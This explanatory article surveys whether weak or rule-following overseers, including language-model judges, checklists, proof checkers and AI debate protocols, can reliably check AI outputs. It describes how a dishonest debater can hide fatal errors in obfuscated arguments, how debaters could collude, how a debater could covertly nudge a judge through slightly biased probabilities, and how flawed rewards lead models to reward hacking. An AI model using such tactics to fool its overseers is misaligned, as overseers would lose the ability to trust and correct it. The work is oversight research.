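# Can an overseer that follows rules without understanding reliably check AI outputs?

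## What is an overseer that follows rules without understanding?

An overseer is the person, model or program whose verdict determines whether an AI output is used or rewarded. Often the overseer could not have produced the output itself. A company may have a small, cheap language model grade a large one's work, ask contract workers with no medical training to mark medical answers against a list of questions, or run a program that compares a final number with a stored one. A judge is an overseer, usually a language model or a person, that reads an output and gives a verdict on it. A weak judge is less able at the task than the model it judges.

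A rubric is a set of written grading criteria, and a checklist is a rubric made up of yes/no checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, says such checks are attractive because the grader has to decide only "whether", never "how much". Understanding here means being able to work out for oneself whether an output is right and why. How far a checklist can substitute for understanding depends on its content and on the grader.

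### Why weak overseers get the job

Part of the reason is volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and measures human review in about 2,100 public code repositories. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. For changes with no detectable AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed near 80%, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate. For changes with traceable AI use, the comment rate fell to 36%. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add, and the public repositories are not the labs' own. But if reviewers formally review the same share of changes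 while giving each line half as much attention, review is becoming a formality.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that no expert could follow. But difficulty also matters, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks beyond the ability of any single expert. Ordinary expert labels are scarce for these tasks, so the method relies on plentiful "complementary" labels, which rule out a wrong answer without giving the right one.

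Experts are also slow, and they tend to check by redoing the work. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people with knowledge of the subject oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most of them began by grading every test themselves and comparing marks, which used up the time the AI had saved. This isn't possible at larger scales. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam problems, required grading 95,072 model answers for just 227 of its problems. People use model judges instead because they are cheap and always available. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb, although such judges both accept bad outputs and reject good ones.

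### The Chinese room

The standard example of following rules correctly without understanding comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and rules in English for matching the symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules and passes back symbols, and the rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He was arguing against the claim that a suitably programmed computer understands language. He argued that he has everything in the room that the computer has and still does not understand Chinese, so the computer does not understand it either.

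The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Alan Turing's 1948 "paper machine", a chess program written as instructions for a person to carry out. The person need not know chess, or even know that the marks on the paper are moves.

Defenders of the systems reply, the most common objection to Searle, agree that the man understands no Chinese. They argue that he is only one part of a larger system, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise all the other parts and work outdoors. The system would then be inside him, and he would still not know which symbol meant "hamburger". This did not persuade defenders of the reply. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that if one part of a system does not understand Chinese, it does not follow that the whole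 system doesn't.

For oversight the quarrel matters less than a premise that both sides accept, namely that the answers coming out of the room are right. Searle could stipulate this. Nobody can stipulate it of a checklist. An employer who wants errors caught may leave open whether the clerk, the rule book or the two together understand anything, but then has to explain how a rule book could yield right verdicts on outputs that its author never saw. (The "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" argument extends the worry to long chains of such clerks.)

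Searle also allowed that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English fully, French less well, German less still, and Chinese not at all. Overseers also vary in how much they understand. A strict rule-follower understands nothing of its task, like Searle with Chinese. It may be a program, a lookup table that pairs each input with a verdict, or a person who applies a rule to symbols without using their meaning. A weak judge is more like Searle reading a German story. It understands some of the text, guesses at the rest, and may rely on features unrelated to whether the text is correct.

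*KCSAT-ML* compared a program with a language-model judge on problems whose answer is a whole number. The program looked for a final number and checked it against the stored answer. It could extract an answer from 74.1% of the outputs and gave no verdict on the rest. The judge, which was given the stored answer, graded all of them. Where both gave a verdict, they agreed 99.31% of the time, and the few disagreements ran in both directions. This is reassuring about the judge, but the comparison leaves out the quarter of outputs that the program couldn't grade, which are the ones a judge is needed for.

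### Three tests of understanding

"The judge understands the task" can mean at least three things, and a judge may have one of them without the others.

Understanding can mean that the judge could do the task itself, which can be tested by giving it the task. A model that passes this test can still be a poor judge, although people who use models as judges often assume that a model able to solve a problem can mark someone else's solution. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 224 real answers from high-school mathematics exams, a level at which language models solve problems almost perfectly. Four models marked the answers using the problem, a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. The best model was two or more points away from the expert's mark on 26.3% of the answers, and the worst on 48.7%. A second human marker, who re-marked 50 of the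 answers, was never that far off. The models did better on solutions written by other language models, which is the case that matters for overseeing AI. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of such errors fell from 28.7% to 12.8%, which is still about one in eight.

Understanding can also mean that the judge can say what is wrong with a flawed output. We can call this the diagnosis test. A judge that only says "reject" may be right by luck or habit. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure that guards against both. The experimenter establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known error, and has the judge locate it by quoting the evidence and recomputing the figures. Because the experimenter knows where the error is, vague criticism earns no credit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar test for people who sign off AI-written research: an oral examination,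 without AI help, on the design and behaviour of what they approved. It would not cover why the underlying neural network behaves as it does, which researchers often cannot explain either.

A judge that finds an error can still reach the wrong verdict, because it also has to decide how serious the error is. Of the 64 answers that Gemini 3 Pro mismarked in the *RealMath-Eval* experiment, the largest group, 26, involved misjudging how serious a mistake was. The model often gave partial credit after a calculation error where the human markers, following the marking scheme, gave none.

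In the third sense, an overseer lacks understanding if its verdict stays the same when the evidence is reversed. Suppose an AI-written summary says that a drug lowered blood pressure and cites a table of trial results. If the table is changed to show that blood pressure rose, a judge that still passes the unchanged summary was relying on something else, perhaps the confident tone or the mere presence of a citation. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a related experiment, in which models marked physics answers with and without a worked solution. Their marking became more accurate with a correct solution and less accurate with a false one. The models were clearly using the solutions, but a marker that understood the physics well would have rejected the false one.

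The evidence test is easy to pass. Although the number-comparing program fails on ability and diagnosis, it passes this test because changing the stored answer reverses its verdict. The test is mainly useful for ruling out judges, since a judge that fails it was not checking the output against that evidence.

### Filters and rewards

A verdict can filter outputs. Accepted outputs go to the user or into the code base, and rejected ones go back for another try or are discarded. Filtering does not change the model that wrote them.

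A verdict can also serve as a reward in training, where it changes the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model to make outputs with high predicted scores more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human comparisons with a language model's, often guided by a list of written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a strict rule-follower, a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. No such program exists for most open-ended writing, which Chen and colleagues say is why rubrics spread from evaluation into training.

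The same blind spot does more harm in a reward than in a filter. A filter that misses one kind of mistake lets those mistakes through, but a reward that misses it also rewards the model for making them, so training makes them more common. The result is called reward hacking, in which a model gets more reward from its overseer without doing the intended task any better.

### False passes and false fails

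An overseer can accept a flawed output, which is a false pass, or reject a correct one, which is a false fail. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, combines both kinds of error, so a useless checker can still have high accuracy.

In a hypothetical batch of 100 answers, 10 are correct and 90 are flawed. Checker A accepts one correct answer and rejects the other 99. Checker B accepts some flawed answers and rejects some correct ones.

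| | Correct answers accepted (of 10) | Flawed answers rejected (of 90) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 1 | 90 | 91% | 55% |
| Checker B | 8 | 81 | 89% | 85% |

A has the higher accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers accepted and the share of flawed answers rejected, so both classes count equally whatever their size. A coin toss scores 50% on this measure, and A scores barely higher. If the next batch is half correct and half flawed, A's plain accuracy drops to 55% while B's is 85%.

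Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why this matters to anyone who uses a judge to compare models. Let *x* be the true share of a model's outputs that are correct, *a* the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of flawed outputs that it accepts. The judge then reports a success rate of

*y* = *ax* + *b*(1 − *x*).

If two models truly differ by Δ*x*, the judge's scores for them differ by (*a* − *b*)Δ*x*. The factor *a* − *b*, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Two models that are 20 points apart would look 2 points apart to checker A, whose J is 0.1, and 14 points apart to checker B, whose J is 0.7.

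A judge with higher accuracy can catch fewer violations. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of which contained one. The judge with 90% accuracy caught 57% of the violations, while the judge with 85% accuracy caught 76%.

Balanced accuracy treats a false pass and a false fail as equally bad, which works for comparing models. It works less well for a safety filter, where one false pass may do more harm than a hundred false fails, so both rates are needed. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a model judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers, while 10.8% were false fails and 0.9% were false passes. The judge rejected 15% of the correct answers, some of which were merely less specific than the official one, and accepted about 3% of the flawed ones. This judge was strict, but *When Answer Evaluation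 Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges tend to over-credit wrong answers when they have no reference answer, which is a known good answer for comparison.

### Sandwiching

Counting false passes requires someone who can tell which outputs are flawed, which the overseer cannot do. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing a task on which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, and having the less capable group try to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. The more capable group would take no part in the supervision. Cotra's example was health advice. The language model GPT-3 had learned more about illness than most people one might ask on the internet, but had no particular tendency to give the best advice it could. A commenter on the post thought that a business owner who knows no law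 and needs a good contract from a lawyer faces much the same problem, and that centuries of practice have produced no good solution.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this "sandwiching" experiment. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors. Non-experts answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat model that was often wrong. One set of questions came from specialised exams. The other covered short stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story.

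| Share of answers correct | Specialised exams | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. The participants found ways to check answers they could not have worked out themselves. They asked the model for a quotation from the story and looked it up, or they asked it whether each answer option was true or false, clearing the conversation between questions, and looked for contradictions. They were less good at judging whether they had succeeded. On the exam questions, answers that received the maximum confidence of 99% in the group's combined vote were right 81% of the time.

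The experiment was small and in some respects easier than real oversight. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each group for doing too well unaided. Answer keys replaced live experts. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which of their methods worked, but a real overseer doesn't get those answers. The design is also limited because it needs someone, or an answer key, that knows better than the model. Cotra hoped that methods that had worked at several levels of human ability would keep working when the model moved a little beyond the best experts.

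More recent work has also replaced the people with language models. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies non-experts who want a website but cannot write a professional specification for it. Its system breaks the job into a tree of small multiple-choice decisions, which the user can also answer with "don't know". Specifications written by GPT-5 met 67% of the user's intended requirements with this system, compared with 50% after ordinary conversation. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulated users with real ones and ran some trials with people, but these scores come from tests in which one language model played the non-expert and another applied the checklist in the expert's place.

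## Can a checker that understands nothing be guaranteed to be right?

A checker that understands nothing can be guaranteed to be right about claims that someone can break into steps small enough to check by rule. Mathematicians and programmers have relied on such checkers for decades. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires, adds theorems about how little of an argument a checker has to read. These theorems have conditions, some of which are hard to meet when checking an AI model's work.

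### Proof checkers

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program in which people or AI models write mathematical proofs in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks each proof using a fixed set of inference rules. One rule permits the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". To check a use of this rule, the kernel confirms that both premises appear earlier in the proof, that the "if" part of the second premise matches the first premise symbol for symbol, and that the "then" part matches the new line. It checks every other line the same way, and accepts the proof if each line passes and the last line is the theorem. Real kernels have more complex rules but apply them just as mechanically.

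The kernel does not need to understand the theorem, because none of these comparisons depends on what P and Q mean. It could not have found the proof, so it fails the ability test completely. Its verdicts are right because logicians showed beforehand that none of the rules leads from true statements to a false one. A chain of steps that follow the rules cannot do so either, whatever its length and whoever wrote it, so the kernel can correctly check proofs that those logicians never saw.

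Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing formal proofs is one of the best uses for language models because, even if a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker could pass an invalid proof only if its kernel had a bug, and the kernel is small enough for people to examine line by line. It routinely rejects sound arguments that skip a step any mathematician could supply, but this matters little when the model can retry.

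*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists some early successes. One is the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof relied on computer calculation, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier turned it into about 60,000 lines of Rocq that the kernel accepts. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C with a machine-checked proof of correctness, dates from the same year. A current case is Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort in 2024 to put the proof into Lean, and how Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, later took up the problem as a test for the company's model Claude.

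A kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. For Fermat's theorem, a reader can check this in a minute because the statement fits on one line. It states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Someone could still forget to exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. That version would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would come to light.

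Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, because the kernel still accepts the proof. Suppose a programmer wants a sorting routine and specifies only that its output must be in ascending order. A routine that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Kleppmann expects that once models write the proofs, the difficulty will move to getting the specification right, which still takes expertise, though writing a specification is much quicker than writing the proof. For many of the outputs that people want checked, such as medical advice or a summary of a report, nobody knows how to write the formal statement, so a kernel can't check them.

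### Checking a single gate

A kernel reads the whole proof. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, and in a later variant called cross-examination, the judge needs to read almost nothing. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the judge needs to read.

They consider a yes-or-no question and a circuit, known to everyone, that computes the answer. A circuit is a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and the last gate outputs the answer. The debaters are called Alice and Bob in this literature. Alice says the answer is 0, and Bob says it is 1.

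1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob accepts her list or points to one gate. This can be a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or the last gate if Alice has written 1 there.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, Alice's value for it, and the values of its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value is wrong, or if it is the last gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

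Suppose a circuit has three gates and the inputs 1, 0, 1 and 1. Gate 1 is the AND of the first two inputs, gate 2 is the AND of the last two, and gate 3 is the OR of gates 1 and 2. The correct gate values are 0, 1 and 1, so Alice is wrong. Here are three of the lists she might write.

| Alice's values for gates 1, 2 and 3 | Bob points to | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | gate 2 | AND of 1 and 1 is 1, but Alice wrote 0 |
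| 0, 1, 0 | gate 3 | OR of 0 and 1 is 1, but Alice wrote 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | gate 3 | Alice's own answer is 1 |

If Alice's answer is false, at least one gate's listed value doesn't follow from that gate's inputs, and Bob can point to it. This is because the circuit's inputs are fixed, so if every gate's value followed from its inputs, every value would be correct, including the final answer. If Alice is right and has filled in the list correctly, any gate Bob picks will pass.

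Pointing to one gate among *s* takes log₂(*s*) bits, and the three values take three more, so the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. This is 13 bits for 1,024 gates, 23 for about a million, and 33 for about a billion. Doubling the circuit adds only one bit to what the judge reads, although it also doubles Alice's list, which the judge doesn't read.

Shallow circuits allow another method, which needs no list. The debaters start at the last gate and work back towards the inputs. At an AND gate Alice points to the input she says is 0, and at an OR gate Bob points to the input he says is 1. When they reach one of the circuit's own inputs, the judge reads it to determine who was right. In a circuit 30 gates deep this takes 31 bits, however wide the circuit is.

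The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues extends this to every problem that efficient debate can decide, meaning debate of reasonable length before a judge with reasonable computing time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had shown that such debates can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For all of these problems, the judge needs to read only O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. In the proof, the debaters first hold the original, longer debate. Alice then writes out the computation that the judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob points to one step of it. The judge only has to check that step, so a lookup table of moderate size can replace it.

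The fixed multiple matters in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, whatever the problem's complexity. But 20 is close to the minimum they prove for any question whose answer can depend on every bit of the input. Their upper bound gives 23 if the circuit has a million gates, and 43 if it has a trillion. Even 43 bits is very little, and a person could check the gate itself in seconds.

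### What the guarantee rests on

The judge in this protocol understands neither the question nor the circuit, so Bob has to supply that understanding. To find a bad gate, he may have to redo Alice's whole computation. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. If Bob is weaker than Alice, has no incentive to look, or colludes with her, the judge receives no objection and accepts a false answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider it especially worrying that debate needs one of the two models to be truthful. The original proposal already acknowledged that debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

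The guarantee also requires a computation that breaks into checkable steps, and agreement beforehand that the computation answers the right question. As with the sorting routine, if the circuit computes the wrong thing, Bob can only confirm that Alice carried out that computation correctly.

Finally, the judge has to be right about the smallest step. For an AND gate, the judge can look up the answer in a table with four rows. But the smallest step in checking a contract might be deciding whether a clause is ambiguous, and people get such questions wrong. Because the judge looks at only one step, a mistake there decides the whole debate.

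Human judgement also explains why this research uses two debaters. Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a weak checker can verify very long computations by questioning a single powerful prover that it does not trust. Their methods need a precise mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, so theorists treat it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings cannot be inspected. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about single provers become false once a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. Adding a second, competing prover allows a weak checker to verify such computations again.

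### Errors that nobody can find

Writing out every step is often impractical, so the original form of debate is recursive. Alice supports her claim with a few subclaims, Bob picks the one he disputes, Alice supports that one with further subclaims, and so on until they reach a subclaim the judge can decide.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a large software change. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function's execution on that input. The reviewer disputes one call to a library, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in use does not behave as documented. The judge then only has to look up which version is in use, without reading the code.

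This works if Bob can tell which subclaim is false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments" and thought the problem might seriously limit debate and related schemes.

Suppose, for example, that *x* is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the possible factors of *x* into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong because a fast procedure, the Miller–Rabin test, shows without finding any factors that *x* is not prime. But the debate requires him to say which range contains a factor, and finding one is so hard that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty. Alice doesn't know where the error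 is either, and she didn't need to know to make the argument.

Bob could guess which subclaim is false, but if one in ten is false at each of ten levels, guessing would lead him to the error only once in ten billion debates. He could also tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. For primes, the judge could avoid this problem by accepting the Miller–Rabin test as evidence. Obfuscated arguments cause the most trouble when the debaters have no such shortcut that the judge would accept.

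### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids the problem by giving up recursion. Alice has to write out her complete argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob reads it all and names one faulty step, and human raters judge that step alone. Bob can find any error because it must lie in some written step, and he can check the steps one at a time. The protocol is called doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs far less still.

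In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same question, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. Real raters disagree, so a second version uses probabilities. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step the model decides to exclude a study because its method has a clear flaw, and gives a ¾ probability that a human rater would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the question goes to raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to ¾; otherwise Bob wins.

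This version also requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to the raters, because tiny errors in many probabilities can add up. If the chance of a "yes" changes by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance of a "yes" on the final conclusion must change by at most *K* points, for some modest *K*. The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K* and does not depend on the length of the argument.

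The number of human judgements needed can be large even though it does not depend on the length. The protocol as printed uses 192 × *d*² × log 100 samples of human judgement to settle a disputed step, where *d* is 150 times *K*. For *K* = 1, that is about 20 million samples. Theorems of this kind seldom aim for small constants, and a working version could presumably use far fewer samples, but the theorem alone does not show that the method is practical.

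Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved their main theorem for varying raters in Lean. The formal version differs from the printed protocol in a few details, including the constants, and they advise readers in doubt to trust the formal ones. Lean's kernel checked only the formal version, so its guarantee applies only to that version.

The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is the written argument it requires. For the software example, the coding model would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument humans can check can be too long for a model to produce, even when a version that another AI could check is quite short. The 2023 paper also leaves open what happens if people answer some questions wrongly.

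### Estimating where the error is

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, keeps recursion and changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the false subclaim.

Alice, the prover, again divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives his probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim. At the last level, the judge compares Bob's final estimate with a human answer. Alice earns a reward in proportion to the size of Bob's error, but only if she predicted its direction.

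Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 90%. He can still maintain that Alice's main claim is certainly false, because it requires all ten to be true. Alice has to pick a subclaim and show that 90% is wrong. She will most likely pick a true one, where Bob was off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same one level down, he will be off by about one point. Since Alice can't find the error either, hiding it from Bob no longer helps her.

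An honest Alice can win because Bob cannot sustain a false estimate. If he starts with one, at some level he either contradicts it, which earns Alice a reward, or stays consistent with it down to the bottom level, where the human answer shows that it is false. Rewards are larger in later rounds, so one such success outweighs all her earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works under two conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she puts forward. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a small number. An argument that draws on many independent studies can be stable, but a mathematical proof with 1,000 necessary steps is not, because one wrong step invalidates it and its ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that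 debaters might give machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

An unstable argument loses even when it is correct, so the judge will reject a true answer if the model can find only unstable arguments for it. The protocol accepts some false fails in order to avoid false passes.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can be wrong about any particular one. The work Bob needs grows very fast with *q*, the number of subclaims per round. The formula contains the factor 2³*ᑫ*, which alone is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its method of constructing the strategy requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy.

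The first version of the paper also had a mistake in its main theorem. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, and joined the paper as authors. According to the acknowledgements, the proof checker Lean exposed gaps in one author's understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

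### Arguments that survive a few errors

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then produced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this protocol, Bob has two options. He can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims, in which case she loses at once. Or he can choose a subclaim at random, with probabilities he works out from the argument's structure, and continue the debate on that subclaim.

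Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding a lie. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could make the difference, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Instead, he wins by showing the judge that her argument is this fragile.

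If each subclaim rests on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, a complete check would cover almost a million items at the lowest level. Bob's chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least (¼)³, or 1 in 64. Running about 300 debates, each ending in a single human judgement, therefore catches a lying Alice 99% of the time.

This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate by working for each individual question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas Bob's good strategy in prover-estimator debate depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Bob's job is also easier, because he needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't have to know whether any of the subclaims are true. The judge understands nothing of the subject and Bob may understand very little of it, but Alice still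 has to be able to answer every subclaim herself.

However, the protocol assumes that the human answers at the bottom are always right, and repeating the debate makes it very sensitive to errors in them. Suppose the judge errs at random on 1% of questions. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of 300 debates about 95% of the time. The judge could count defeats instead of treating the first as decisive, but it would take many more debates to tell an honest debater who loses 1% of them from a liar who may lose only 2.5%. The extra debates would not help at all if people consistently get the same questions wrong.

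Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better than theirs. With *d* levels and sensitivity ρ at each level, any such protocol needs a number of human answers that grows as ρ*ᵈ*, as theirs does. To do much better, researchers would need to know something about how people's answers relate to one another.

With a strong enough assumption of this kind, the overseer doesn't need Bob. Chen, Kalai and Xi describe protocols in which a single prover has to convince a checker that it correctly carried out a long computation that includes many questions to people. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single prover can't do this in general. The checker has to verify every answer if the result depends on all of them.

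A guarantee becomes possible if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the answers are wrong. The checker can then test a random sample of the answers. If a false result requires at least 5% of the recorded answers to be wrong, a sample of 90 will catch a wrong one about 99% of the time when the result is false. To stop the prover from changing its record once it learns which answers the checker wants to see, one of the protocols makes it first send a checksum, a short code computed from the whole record. Chen, Kalai and Xi think that developers could often make a task robust by rephrasing each question or putting it to several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless mistakes, but not with mistakes that most people share.

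Another of their protocols works when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a type of formula. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so comparing them at one random point almost always reveals a difference. Any database can be put into this form, and the checker then needs only one query, but human judgement has no known formula of this kind.

### What else the judge learns

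All these results concern whether the verdict is right. A debater can often win with any of several correct arguments, and its choice among them can influence the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater correctly argues that it is, but selects its evidence so that the judge also believes neglected maintenance was to blame, which nobody asked about or checked.

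Holland and colleagues analyse how Alice could send signals in doubly-efficient debate, where she states a probability at every step. The rules have to tolerate small inaccuracies because honest estimates vary, so Alice can push each probability slightly up or down and stay within the tolerance every time. Each push reveals very little, but the pushes add up over a long debate, even though the verdict remains correct. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob also object to a series of estimates that all lean the same way. Letting him examine a longer series allows him to catch smaller pushes, but it gives the judge more work.

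Sometimes the checker should learn as little as possible. An employer may need to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records an AI model used to assess this. Cryptographers call a proof "zero knowledge" if it convinces the checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Such proofs exist for a very wide range of ordinary computations. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) examines whether they are also possible when the computation consults an oracle, such as a physician or a laboratory test.

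In general, a checker cannot be certain that a claim is true without learning the secret behind it, even if the checker is allowed as much time as the computation itself. The proof uses a huge table of random bits with one row for each possible secret. The claim is that some row is all zeros, and the secret is which row it is. If a checker could be sure of this without looking at that row, a cheat could choose any row, pretend it was all zeros, and otherwise behave as an honest prover would. The checker would then accept a false claim. So it has to look at the row, and to do that it has to know the secret. Similarly, a drug company cannot have an outside laboratory test a secret molecule without handing over a sample, which the laboratory could analyse.

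Adding a second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only Alice knows it, the argument about the table applies to Bob and the judge together.

Chiesa and colleagues got around this by having the oracle sign its answers. Here, the physician digitally signs each answer to the model's questions about the records. The model does not reveal the records or the answers, but uses standard cryptographic methods to prove that it holds validly signed answers that lead to its conclusion. The employer can check this proof quickly without seeing the records or consulting the physician.

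The method is useful even when nothing is secret, because it needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. But the employer must trust the physician to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key safe. A valid signature shows only that the physician gave a particular answer, which may be mistaken.

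## Can many small steps, none of them understood, add up to sound oversight?

Small steps can add up to a sound verdict if somebody who understands the whole task designs them, as logicians did with the rules of a proof checker. Debate also relies on understanding, because the debaters have to follow the argument even if the judge does not. Paul Christiano, who co-invented debate, has also proposed using a large group of workers as the overseer. Each worker sees a small piece of the task, and possibly nobody sees the whole. Critics doubt that anyone could trust such a group. Experiments have mostly tested whether people can split up this kind of work at all, and the results are mixed.

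### Splitting a question among copies

Christiano's method, iterated amplification, starts with an overseer, usually a person, who faces a question too hard to answer alone. The overseer splits it into easier questions, gives each to a model that has learned to answer as the overseer would, and combines the answers. These copies of the overseer can split their own questions in the same way. To check an AI-written report on a new drug, for example, the overseer might ask one copy whether the cited trials exist and another whether the report's figures match those trials.

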